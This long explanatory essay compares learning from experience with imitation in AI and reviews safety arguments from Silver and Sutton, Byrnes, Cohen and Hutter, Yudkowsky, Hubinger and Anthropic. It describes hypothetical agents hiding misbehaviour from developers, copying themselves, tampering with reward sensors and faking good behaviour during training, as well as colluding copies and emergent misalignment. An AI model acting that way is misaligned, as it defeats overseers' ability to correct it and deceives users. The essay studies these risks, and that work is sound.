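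The company's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about as much as a few light bulbs. Javed concedes that this is impossible with current memory chips and hopes to see it in five to ten years. Sutton's supporting calculation assumes that efficiency doubles every 18 months, which gives a hundredfold gain in ten years. At that rate, five years gives only a tenfold gain, so reaching the goal in five years would require an agent of that size that could already run on 200 watts.

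Sutton is less opposed to human data than his reputation suggests. He told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning should be "friends", and Javed said developers can do as much pretraining as they like, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. Leaving human data behind can therefore mean starting without it, as Ineffable plans, or starting with it and then learning mostly from experience. AlphaProof's success supports the second approach more than the first.

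### Does imitation cap ability at the human level?

Silver and Sutton write that human-centred training prevents agents from going beyond existing human knowledge. However, the chess experiments in *Transcendence* show that a model trained to imitate human players can play better than they do, because sampling at a low temperature can cancel out many of their individual mistakes.

The temperature formula shows why this method can't also produce new ideas. If a model gives action a the probability p(a), then at temperature T the probability becomes

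p(a)^(1/T) / Σ p(b)^(1/T)

where the sum covers all possible actions b. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a lower one makes likely actions more likely. Take a position in which the model gives move A 69.3%, move B 29.7% and move C 1%, and suppose that C is the best move by far. At a temperature of 0.5, A rises to 84.5%, B falls to 15.5% and C falls to 0.02%. Lowering the temperature has nearly halved the chance of the weaker common move, but it has almost eliminated the discovery. An action with a probability of zero stays at zero at every temperature.

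Voting also fails when people share a mistake. If 60% of the sources give the same wrong answer and 40% give the right one, a perfect imitator is right 40% of the time. At a very low temperature it is always wrong. Voting works when errors are scattered and the right answer is the most common one. It can therefore combine several mediocre players into a better one, but it could not have produced a modern physician from medieval ones, because they shared many of the same mistakes.

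A developer could instead sample many times at the normal temperature. In 300 attempts, a move with a 1% probability has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. But the developer then needs a way to identify it as the best move, such as the result of a game or an experiment. The system then no longer relies on imitation alone, and Silver and Sutton would say it has begun to use experience.

But a discovery can go "beyond existing human knowledge" in two ways. Some discoveries need an observation that nobody has made, such as how a new drug affects patients, so human text can't supply it. Others, including many theorems, follow from facts that people already have but have never put together. An imitator that has learned facts from many specialists, and has learned from human examples how to combine them, might reach such a result without new observations. Abreu and colleagues found a simple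 version of this when their model combined facts that didn't appear together in any single source. Silver and Sutton list new theorems alongside new technologies and scientific breakthroughs, but their argument is much stronger for discoveries that depend on experiments.

An imitator can also exceed any one person without making discoveries. A model that has learned only to match a competent professional in each of a hundred fields has more breadth than any human. It may also work faster. If 10,000 copies each worked ten times as fast as a person, they would do 100,000 person-years of work in a year. Copies share the same mistakes, so adding more of them doesn't correct errors the way adding independent people might. But a large group of merely competent researchers can achieve a great deal.

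Such a group could also run experiments and write down the results for other copies to read. Human science works much like this, and most scientists are not geniuses. The copies would be learning from experience even if their weights never changed. Javed accepts that new text in a model's context changes what it does, but he thinks deeper learning requires changing the weights. He compares it to people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and cannot walk, then relearn over two or three years by watching their feet. He may be right that written notes could not replace that kind of learning, but they may still be enough for much of science and engineering, where people already pass on most of what they know in writing.

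Imitation therefore limits ability, but the limit is higher than the skill of the people in the data. It applies most clearly to skills nobody has demonstrated and facts nobody has observed. Silver and Sutton are right that a system needs some kind of feedback from the world to learn those.

### A reward that people can correct

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their agents would bring new risks. An agent that acts alone for months gives people fewer chances to intervene, and one that has moved away from human ways of thinking may be harder to understand. A single measured reward would also be a poor guide to what a user wants.

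They propose a reward function that is itself a neural network. It takes in the agent's interactions with the user and with the environment, and it combines measured signals to suit the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The user reports how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts the combination. The essay describes this as optimisation on two levels, which can be written as

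- lower level: the agent finds the policy π that gets the most reward r_φ
- upper level: the system finds the settings φ for which that policy gets the best feedback from the user.

A small amount of human feedback can redirect an agent that otherwise learns from measurements. Suppose the reward is one point for every thousand steps and one for every hour of sleep. A plan with 20,000 steps and five hours of sleep scores 25, and a plan with 10,000 steps and eight hours scores 18, so the agent urges the user to follow the first. When the user complains of exhaustion, the system raises the value of an hour of sleep to five points. The plans now score 45 and 50, and the agent switches to the healthier one.

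Silver and Sutton apply the same idea to a famous thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth. They write that, with their design, signs of human concern could change the reward well before that point. They compare this with the way people revise the targets they set for one another when someone games them, and they admit that it doesn't guarantee alignment. They add two other safety benefits, that an agent that keeps learning can notice it is causing distress and change its behaviour, and that the slowness of physical experiments may limit how fast AI can improve itself.

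### Correcting an agent that expects correction

In April 2025, Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give reinforcement learning agents safe goals, published a detailed objection to Silver and Sutton's plan for controlling future AI systems. He agrees that these systems will probably learn mainly from experience and become far more capable than people, but he thinks the plan would fail.

Developers of reinforcement learning systems usually work by trial and error. They train an agent, see it do something they didn't want, change the reward or the environment, and train it again. In a well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game went in circles collecting points and never finished the course. A designer who sees this can change how the game awards points. Byrnes expects this approach to keep working for some time and to produce impressive and profitable systems.

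He argues that it stops working once an agent can plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. If the agent is pursuing something its developers don't want, being corrected would make it less likely to succeed, so a good plan would avoid alarming them. The agent might behave well while people are watching, gather resources, or copy itself to computers they don't control. The developers would see good behaviour and conclude that they had fixed the reward.

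Adjusting the reward in response to feedback doesn't solve this problem if every available reward has the same flaw. In the fitness example, suppose a third plan is to tamper with the tracker so that it reports 60,000 steps and eight hours of sleep. That plan scores 68 under the first set of values and 100 under the second. It beats the other two plans under any values that reward steps and don't penalise sleep, so changing the balance between the two can't rule it out. The user could penalise tampering, but only after finding out about it. Using satisfaction as the reward has a similar flaw, because the agent could deceive or pressure the user into reporting satisfaction.

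Byrnes adds that an agent may pursue something other than its reward. The agent learns to estimate future reward and chooses plans using that estimate. The estimate may be wrong for an unfamiliar plan, and the actual reward can correct it only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the plan was to escape or to rewrite the reward function. He points out that people do something similar when they refuse an addictive drug they would enjoy, or take medication that makes alcohol unpleasant, to protect their present goals from a change in what they find rewarding.

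Silver and Sutton's own list of safety benefits makes this objection harder to dismiss. An agent that can recognise human concern can either stop doing what causes it or hide what would cause it. Its choice depends on its goals, which the correction was supposed to fix. Physical experiments are slow, which gives people more time, but people also need to see that something is wrong.

The failure may not be inevitable. Developers have a commercial motive to deal with reward hacking, since customers don't want agents that cheat, and the methods developers find might work on stronger systems too. Feedback might also give an agent acceptable goals before the agent can resist correction. Byrnes himself thinks a solution probably exists but that nobody has found it. His argument is a prediction about agents with long-term goals and great skill at planning, so a record of successful corrections in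 weaker agents doesn't refute it. Silver and Sutton would expect the same record if they were right.

One way to reduce the danger is to reward only short-term results, but this would sacrifice the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Researchers at DeepMind have studied one such method, MONA, partly to stop agents from learning effective strategies that people can't understand. Silver and Sutton consider discovering such strategies one of the main benefits of learning from experience.

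Sutton replied to Byrnes on X that same month. In an earlier talk, he had objected to treating AIs that don't yet exist as outsiders and assuming they will be terrible. Byrnes answers that the essay itself predicts future agents' abilities from their algorithms, and that the same reasoning can be applied to their goals. When Sequoia Capital's interviewers asked Sutton in 2026 whether success at Oak Lab would make humans irrelevant, he said that he did not think so at all and that the world would become more interesting for them. He described his biggest ambition as a mind that keeps its own knowledge coherent as it learns. That would help keep an agent's beliefs accurate, but an agent with accurate beliefs can still pursue a harmful goal.

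Silver has signed a public statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The question of goals is especially pressing for his company, because a superlearner with no pretraining would start without human habits. Any concern it had for people would have to come from its rewards and experience, whereas a language model has already learned from human text how people usually treat one another.

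## The case that imitating people is safe

A system that learned only by copying people might be safe because people don't wipe out humanity. Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind make this argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) and defend it against six objections. They think that some kinds of AI could cause human extinction, and they want to distinguish those from the kinds that probably couldn't.

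Their argument has four steps:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who gained it would accept human extinction.
3. A system that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human.
4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, so it will probably do no such thing.

The first step is true, but nobody has ever had the chance to take total control, so history contains no evidence of how people would behave with that much power. Some of them would surely use it to rule over everyone else. This is a bigger problem for the claim that an imitator wouldn't seize control than for the claim that it wouldn't cause extinction, because a tyrant would still want people to rule. The first step also has a more practical use, because human data contains no working plan for taking over the world if nobody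 has ever done it.

The last step is harder to assess, because a system can have a very low loss and still occasionally do something no person would do. When people choose one action 70% of the time and another 30%, a perfect imitator's loss is 0.611. If the imitator instead gives one thousandth of its probability to an action nobody takes, its loss rises only to 0.612. Over a million such decisions, it would take that action about a thousand times.

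Random errors are very unlikely to lead to a takeover, which would require a long series of well-chosen steps. But a part of the network that pursued its own goal could produce such a series, and most of the objections concern how an imitator might come to contain a part like that.

### A part that decides what to think about

The oldest objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) is about an "Oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions. Yudkowsky argued that an Oracle would need goals to think, because it would have to choose which information to acquire, which methods to use and how to improve its own code. He was replying to people who propose an Oracle, who often assume that it would need no goals.

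Cohen and Hutter restate this as an objection to imitators. Predicting people very well may require choosing where to direct attention. Whatever makes those choices has the goal of predicting accurately, and most goals are easier to reach with control over all of humanity's resources. This part of the system would notice that and try to take control.

Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part needs a model of what each choice leads to in order to choose between calculations. In a simple model, its choices affect only the calculation, which ends when the prediction comes out. In a more complicated one, they also affect a computer on Earth, and through it the rest of the world. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because the choices have never had a visible effect outside the calculation before it finished. The simple model is also all the part needs, since nothing that happens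 after the prediction can make it more accurate. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect the part to use the simple model, in which taking over the world isn't an option.

Cohen and Hutter point out that a model used for making choices must also cover the actions the system doesn't take. A description of Earth includes only what actually happens. So even if an imitator has to understand Earth, including the computer it runs on, to predict people, its model would still need to include how each possible choice affects the world before it could be used for making choices. Adding this makes the model more complicated.

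Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for the system he was writing about, an Oracle that gathers information and rewrites its own code, because such a system has to learn how its actions change things. Cohen and Hutter's argument is stronger for a network that makes one prediction from a fixed input. Its weak point is the assumption that a learned part would settle on the simplest adequate model, which they treat as common knowledge and don't defend in detail. Training data from the internet includes a great deal about computers, so a network might need less than they suppose to connect its choices to the outside world. Even then, it would make little sense for the network to take over the world to improve a prediction due in a fraction of a second.

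### A planner inside the imitator

Yudkowsky made a second objection on Twitter in January 2023. He argued that if a system can simulate a person doing means-end reasoning (working out which actions would achieve a goal), then some part of the system can do that reasoning. The tweet Cohen and Hutter quote makes only this point about ability. They add the step that would make it dangerous, in which the reasoning part discovers that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends, and then controls them.

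They answer that planning something is different from doing it. A planner takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of what those actions do, and returns a plan. Suppose an imitator is simulating someone who wants to manufacture computers and can send emails and use a bank account. Its planner might work out which emails to send, but no computers get built unless something sends those emails, and the objection gives no reason why the imitator would. They add that predicting people requires planning as people do, which is fairly well but a bit lazily. It doesn't require planning that would use every available resource to make sure of success.

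The reply is convincing for a system that only produces predictions. It is weaker for an AI agent with a real email account, because the agent's outputs become real actions. But if the imitation is good, the agent sends the emails a person would have sent, to get something a person would have wanted. Yudkowsky is still right that the ability is there, and it matters more if later training gives the planner a goal that didn't come from imitating anyone.

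### Predicting what people could not predict

The planner might also be more capable than the people it imitates. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that predicting human text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person who wrote "8,633, 89, 97" could start with 89 and 97 and multiply them. A model predicting the text from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to find the factors. If the primes are large enough, no person could find them from the product, even though the writer could still multiply them easily.

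Ordinary text has the same feature. The results section of a scientific paper reports the outcome of an experiment, but a model has to predict that outcome without running the experiment. People may spend hours on a paragraph that the model must predict one word at a time, with limited computation for each word. Yudkowsky also compares a predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which mistakes they will make. She can play the part accurately without being prone to those mistakes herself.

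This is a good argument against a human ceiling on ability. The training objective keeps rewarding better prediction after a model reaches human level, although that doesn't guarantee any particular model will get further. Yudkowsky also says it would be surprising if such models ended up thinking the way humans do. Several readers objected in the comments that the difficulty of a task doesn't determine how a trained network performs it.

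The effect on the safety argument is smaller. The loss still falls only when the model gives more probability to what people wrote, so a predictor with superhuman knowledge of a mediocre thief should produce the thief's mediocre plan. But a strong enough predictor, asked to continue a list of numbers and their factors, would supply factors of a new number that no person could have found from that number. The finished list looks like something a human wrote, but no human could have written it in that order with the same information. A model that imitates human documents can therefore do things that a person in its position couldn't. Factoring large numbers wouldn't by itself let a model take over, but it could be harmful because some encryption depends on factoring being hard.

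### Imitating well while waiting

The objection that researchers discuss most often is that a model might imitate people during training in order to do something else later. It comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They consider a trained network that itself searches for ways to reach some objective, and they ask whether this would be the objective its developers trained it on. They describe the relationship like this:

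θ* = arg max_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

O_base is the developers' objective, which in imitation learning is a low loss. O_mesa is the objective the network has learned. Training selects the parameters whose policy scores best on O_base. The network follows that policy because it serves O_mesa, but O_mesa is not part of the score. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp, nothing else does, and an agent gets a reward when the lamp is on. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons will behave identically, so a score based on behaviour can't distinguish them.

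In the deceptive case, the network contains an agent that has its own goal and knows it is in training. If it imitates people badly, training will change its parameters and perhaps its goal. It therefore imitates them well until training ends, and then acts on its goal. Throughout training, it behaves the same way as an honest imitator.

Cohen and Hutter first question whether the agent would have the beliefs it needs. The network uses the agent only to help predict people, which doesn't require the agent to think of itself as lasting beyond the current calculation. The agent has never observed the network affecting the world. It also doesn't need a view about which part of the world it is, since existing planning programs work without one. This reply was probably stronger in 2019 than it is now, because language models' training data includes many descriptions of how developers train and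 deploy them. Models learn the relevant facts from these descriptions, but that doesn't mean they have a goal that makes the facts useful.

Their other reply is better. A deceptive imitator must contain everything an honest one does, since it also has to work out what a person would do. The hidden agent's only job during training is to approve that answer every time, and as Cohen and Hutter put it, "A rock could do that." Training keeps adjusting all the parameters to improve prediction. The parameters that make up the agent would improve prediction more if they did something useful, such as identifying exceptions, so training should gradually remove the agent. The agent can't prevent this, because its only choice is whether to approve the answer, and disapproving would change its parameters even more.

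The same parameters might do both jobs. Cohen and Hutter compare this case to a network that has learned to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If its developers stop training it on recordings, it will gradually lose the ability to name artists as its parameters adapt to pictures.

That is the catastrophic forgetting that Sutton and Javed want to eliminate at Oak Lab. If developers learn to build networks that keep unused skills, a hidden agent might last longer too. Cohen and Hutter also don't estimate how quickly training would remove the agent, and real training stops after a limited time. They say this is "not a knockdown argument" and depends on the design of the network.

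Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that deception might happen, and Cohen and Hutter note that the examples in that work involve reinforcement learning. An agent trained for reward can earn it by planning towards a goal, so training favours keeping the planner. In a pure imitator, a planner with a separate goal does not improve the predictions. The objection is therefore considerably weaker for imitation, though nobody has ruled out deception there.

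### Three other routes to a takeover

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2016 that a very general predictor might give serious weight to the hypothesis that its data came from a distant civilisation. The civilisation would broadcast accurate human behaviour until the predictor relied on it, then insert a few well-timed errors to gain influence over our world. Cohen and Hutter reply that it is simpler to suppose that the data comes directly from our world than from beings simulating it. A blog post, *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, adds that practical predictors favour explanations that are quick to compute, whereas simulating a whole universe is extremely slow. Christiano thinks only that the argument might apply to real systems.

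In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger objects that an imitator might learn a slightly wrong version of human planning. People plan for a limited time ahead and want a limited amount, and an imitator might leave out these limits because planning without them is simpler to describe. Cohen and Hutter answer that human data is full of people stopping well short of taking over the world, so a model without the limits would predict that data badly. Krueger had acknowledged that mistakes in imitation might be fairly harmless and that he was very uncertain how much the problem mattered.

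Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) describes an AI that reads about a villainous AI called Clippy, suspects that it may be Clippy, and starts to act like it. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human author who writes such a story doesn't know how to take over the real world, so an imitation of the author wouldn't know either. The AI in the story is also not a pure imitator, because its designers train it to earn rewards as well, and it decides to become Clippy because it expects an enormous reward.

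### Harm short of extinction

Cohen and Hutter argue only that imitators are unlikely to cause extinction. People lie and steal, and a faithful imitator would sometimes do the same. If one expense claim in a thousand is fraudulent, a perfect imitator that files a million claims will commit fraud about a thousand times. Most employers would not accept this from software, even though people commit fraud at the same rate.

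The rate also depends on whom the model is imitating. A language model learns from many kinds of writer and uses the text it is given to predict which kind is likely to come next. Branwen's story mentions a real example, in which a model given code with subtle security flaws tends to continue it with more flawed code. Similarly, a conversation that reads like one between criminals makes criminal replies more likely. A model imitating a criminal can do real damage if it has access to a bank account, even if it could never take over the world.

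Another worry, raised by a commenter in a discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, is that humans may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and so neither would their imitations. An AI system could easily be in such circumstances. It might hold thousands of conversations at once, be told that its work will be copied and reused, or have access to systems that no single employee would control. Few human examples show what a decent person would do in that position, and a good imitation of an ordinary person might not be good enough.

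### How small errors grow

An imitator's own mistakes can also lead it into situations that people seldom reach, where it has fewer training examples to follow and is more likely to make another mistake. For example, a network that learns to steer from a good driver may see almost no examples of a car halfway off the road.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much damage this can do. Suppose an imitator makes the wrong choice with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets, and that a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. If J is the total expected cost, π is the imitator's policy and π* is the expert's, then

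J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The square comes from mistakes that the imitator can't undo. A mistake at the first step can spoil all T steps, one at the second step can spoil T − 1, and so on. Adding these up gives

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

so while mistakes are still rare, a task ten times as long has roughly a hundred times the expected damage. If the imitator recovers at once from every mistake, the damage is only εT. The difference is large even when the imitator is right 99.9% of the time:

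| Steps in the task | Expected bad steps with immediate recovery | Expected bad steps with no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

One remedy is to have the expert help with the situations the imitator actually gets into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced a method called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The imitator acts, the expert labels each situation with what the imitator should have done, and the imitator trains on the old and new examples together, so it learns how to recover. In a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods. With DAgger, the extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the imitator's own situations and u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over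 afterwards. When an expert can put things right within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), methods like DAgger can't improve on plain imitation in the worst case.

Plain imitation may also be more reliable than the formula with T² suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied imitators trained with the cross-entropy loss, which is also used for language models. They assumed that the imitator uses the same policy at every step and that its network can represent the expert's policy. If the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, the bound on the imitator's shortfall grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If the total reward also has a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, the bound doesn't grow with length. Imitators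 that learned a simulated walking task and an Atari game did no worse, relative to the expert, when the researchers made the tasks longer. The results for generating text were similar but less clear.

People don't always make the same choice in the same situation, though. Foster and colleagues proved that when an expert's choices vary, the imitator's errors sometimes must grow with the square of the task's length, unless mistakes are recoverable. Whether an imitator of people accumulates errors therefore depends largely on the task. A wrong turn in an essay is easy to correct, and human text contains many examples of people noticing and correcting mistakes, but deleting the only copy of a database is much harder to undo.

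Compounding error weakens Cohen and Hutter's premise that an advanced imitator imitates well, at least on long tasks. An imitator that has drifted from what a human would do is more likely to act incoherently than to pursue a plan, so compounding error doesn't make extinction much more likely, though it could still cause serious accidents. Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda had worked on this problem earlier in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), which describes an imitator that queries the human for help when it is uncertain. They proved an upper limit on how likely an event can be with the imitator in charge if it would have been unlikely with the human in charge. The queries quickly become rarer, but someone has to be available to answer them.

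### Many copies at once

Cohen and Hutter's first premise is about individual humans, but a developer can run thousands of copies of an imitator, each working faster than a person. Each copy might behave like a competent professional while the group does something no group of people has been able to do. The training data contains no examples of how such a group behaves.

Copies may also remove an ordinary protection against conspiracies, the need for many people to agree to take part. Suppose a crime needs ten people, and one person in ten would join. If the ten decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is one in ten billion. But if a developer makes ten copies of an imitator mid-conversation, after it has settled into the role of one person, all ten may agree if that person would join. The chance that all ten agree is then close to one in ten. Copies that start from separate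 conversations would behave more like independent people.

None of this gives the copies a reason to want human extinction, so the second premise still applies. But groups of people have overthrown governments without any member having unusual ability. Even if one copy of an imitator is no more dangerous than one person, many copies working together could be much more dangerous.

### Which systems the argument covers

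The argument applies most directly to systems that have learned only from human examples, such as the chess program Maia or a language model trained only to predict human text. The language model would still qualify after fine-tuning on answers written by people. Such a model stops learning when its training ends. If its developers then let it learn from its own successes and failures, as a human employee does on the job, the argument does not cover what it learns that way.

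None of the leading AI assistants is a pure imitator. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents that a KL penalty keeps close to a purely predictive base model, and they argue that this penalty can fail. Even the base models now learn partly from text generated by earlier AI systems trained for reward. The fact that no human has taken over the world is weak evidence about what those systems would do.

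Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict highly capable agents that plan over long periods. They advise against putting the same burdens on systems that imitate people, because doing so would delay those restrictions. Under that advice today, the lighter rules would apply to very few of the AI systems that people use. To qualify, the companies that make the leading assistants would have to give up reinforcement learning, which is how their models learn to reason.

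## What reinforcement learning adds to a model trained on human text

Steven Byrnes thinks that the leading AI assistants get their decency from imitating people and that reinforcement learning dilutes it. Researchers at Anthropic have proposed a more hopeful account, in which later training mostly selects and refines one of the human-like characters that a base model can already play. If they are right, reinforcement learning could strengthen a good character as well as a bad one. On both accounts, today's models still depend heavily on human text. The accounts differ most over what would happen if rewards shaped much more of a model's behavior.

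### Where an imitator gets its decency

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) notes that pretraining directly turns an observation of what somebody did into a tendency to do the same. Byrnes argues that people don't learn this way, because hearing a word and saying it involve different brain signals, and because people copy others only when they want to. For example, someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, or avoid it because a person they despise does it.

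A system that learned only from reward would not be inclined to copy the people it watched. Byrnes imagines seeing a man called Ahmed queue and get ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that queueing leads to ice cream, which is useful if it wants some, but gains no reason to respect the queue or care whether Ahmed gets served. Understanding Ahmed's wishes wouldn't change this, since hunters also work out what an animal is thinking before they kill it.

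*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) applies this to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. An AI that founds companies or invents new sciences needs a way to find good actions, because random ones would almost never work. Byrnes knows of only two that work in practice. One is to imitate people who are good at the task. The other, which he calls consequentialism, is to want a certain result and search for actions that bring it about, as reinforcement learning agents and planning programs do. The search accepts any action that helps, so a rule like "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". People mostly avoid this, he says, because evolution gave them social instincts. Nobody yet knows how to write a reward function to do the same for an AI.

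He sees two possible futures. In one, language models keep getting most of their abilities from imitation. He expects such models never to go far beyond human knowledge, and somebody eventually builds superintelligence another way. In the other, somebody gets language models far beyond human knowledge by making them rely on consequentialism. He expects the resulting AI to be ruthless in both cases unless researchers find a remedy first.

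Byrnes illustrates going far beyond human knowledge by imagining millions of language models left in a sealed box with a virtual world for thousands of years. People in a similar position invented language, science and industry. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks their errors would pile up if they kept whatever seemed right. Keeping what worked would gradually replace human text with results as the source of their behaviour.

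A commenter replied that people also keep the ideas that work, but social instincts stop most people from becoming ruthless. A good enough imitator might therefore copy both the way people invent things and their decency. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate someone who hasn't studied a subject and someone who has studied it for a month, but can't imitate the month of learning well enough to learn a completely new subject the same way. His two futures depend on this claim about how well models generalise. If he is wrong, a model could go far beyond human knowledge in a recognisably human way.

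### How far reasoning training has gone

Byrnes thinks that rewards still explain only a small part of what language models can do. When a model does something skilful, he wrote in 2025, the explanation is 99% that people would do it in similar circumstances. He illustrated this with invented figures for the chance that a model answers a request for a difficult mathematical proof correctly. The gain at each stage can be measured in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the probability:

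bits = log₂(probability after / probability before)

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After preference tuning | 1% | 3.3 |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies 95% of the bits in this example, slightly less than his 99%, but this supports the same conclusion. Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, repeats the exercise with different invented figures and gets 322 bits from imitation and 10 from reinforcement learning.

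He also points out that models still write out their reasoning in mostly readable language, although the reward usually depends only on the answer, not on whether the reasoning is readable, and that companies still pay for examples to imitate. He cites studies in which base models solved many of the same problems as reasoning models when given many attempts, but warns that these studies used older, open models.

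His example of a larger contribution is AlphaZero, which rebuilt and surpassed centuries of human knowledge of its games. Language models instead absorb human knowledge through imitation, and reinforcement learning then adjusts it. When an AI system settled the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, mathematicians could follow the result using concepts they already had. The result is still impressive, but their ability to follow it this way suggests that the model was working largely with human ideas.

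Counting bits is less useful for judging a model's safety than its ability. One commenter pointed out that most of what a model learns in pretraining is facts, such as which pastry a bakery is known for, while its goals may take very little information to specify. Picking one character out of a thousand equally likely ones takes only 10 bits, the amount that Byrnes credits to reinforcement learning in his second example. Reinforcement learning could therefore supply 3% of the bits and still determine what kind of character the model has. Byrnes replied that pretraining also teaches goals. A base model that continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat has learned something close to a goal, and would act on it if it had the tools.

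Byrnes uses three pie charts to describe how training affects a model's character. They divide its behaviour into niceness that lasts, niceness that would turn into betrayal if the opportunity arose, and everything else, such as grumpy or incoherent behaviour. After pretraining, lasting niceness far outweighs the treacherous kind, because people who behave well in internet text seldom turn on others when circumstances change. Preference tuning removes most of the visible bad behaviour but can't distinguish the two kinds of niceness, so their ratio stays the same. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then favours success by any available means, which Byrnes expects to increase the treacherous share. Developers could reduce the damage by fixing tasks that reward cheating, though he doubts that they could eliminate it.

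Byrnes's charts sketch his theory and aren't based on measurements. He says that today's models are ruthless only some of the time, and that he doesn't know how quickly reinforcement learning dilutes their niceness. He also doesn't think imitation guarantees good conduct. Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, made death threats, and according to him it had no reinforcement learning. He considers its misbehaviour humanlike, unlike the single-minded pursuit of a goal that he sees in some newer models. He argues that if a small contribution from reinforcement learning already causes such single-mindedness, a larger one should worry people more.

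### Selecting a character

Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that to predict text well, a base model has to learn to simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems in it, which the paper calls personas. In this account, post-training refines one persona, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished product behaves. Anthropic's short announcement of the theory, *Persona selection model*, goes further, saying that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

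On this view, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose a model initially gives a 99% probability to the Assistant being honest and 1% to it being malicious, and then trains on a reply that a malicious character is 50 times as likely to give as an honest one. If the model updated by Bayes' rule, the probability that the Assistant is malicious would rise to 34% after one such example and to 96% after two. Replies that an honest character is more likely to give would lower that probability.

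The theory explains some experimental results. When researchers trained a model to use outdated names for birds, it said that the United States had 38 states, as if it were living in the 19th century. Another model, trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, also began to express a desire to harm people. That effect disappears if the requests explicitly ask for insecure code, because an honest character would then write it too and the example no longer suggests malice. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to be a bully. Developers can use this technique, called inoculation prompting, to change what a model learns from a reward.

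Evidence from inside the networks also suggests that post-training mostly reuses what a model learned in pretraining. In a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned, researchers found a pattern of activity that largely controlled the bad behaviour. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in its pretraining text. In another study, fewer than 1% of the patterns identified were specific to the model after post-training. However, Marks and colleagues warn that patterns from pretraining may be easier to identify.

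The theory has mostly explained results after they appeared. In comments on the version of *The persona selection model* posted to the forum LessWrong, a critic argued that the theory could have explained the opposite result of the insecure code experiment equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm, so the theory might have predicted that the model would become careless. A co-author replied that the security flaws in the examples looked deliberate because there was no apparent reason for them. The critic disagreed, but admitted that the result with the bird names was harder to explain away.

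A supporter in the same discussion suggested more direct tests of the theory. Suppose a model reads many documents about an assistant called John, who likes football, Renaissance art and the beach. If the theory is right, training the model to like the beach should make it more likely to share John's other tastes. If the model also reads about Sam, who likes the beach, basketball and Dutch art, researchers could measure how many more documents about John it takes before the model reliably likes football. The supporter believes pretraining provides a model's knowledge and abilities, while the Assistant is responsible for almost all of its goal-directed behaviour.

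Marks and colleagues are less sure of the supporter's position, which they call the operating system view because it holds that the network runs the character without having goals of its own. The opposite view is that the network is a "shoggoth", a fictional monster, that wears the Assistant as a mask while pursuing its own goals. An intermediate possibility is that training might add a simple mechanism that switches between characters. For example, suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about them only up to 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, they might get one that plays Bob whenever the subject comes up and Alice the rest of the time. The system would then be deceiving its users even though neither character was lying.

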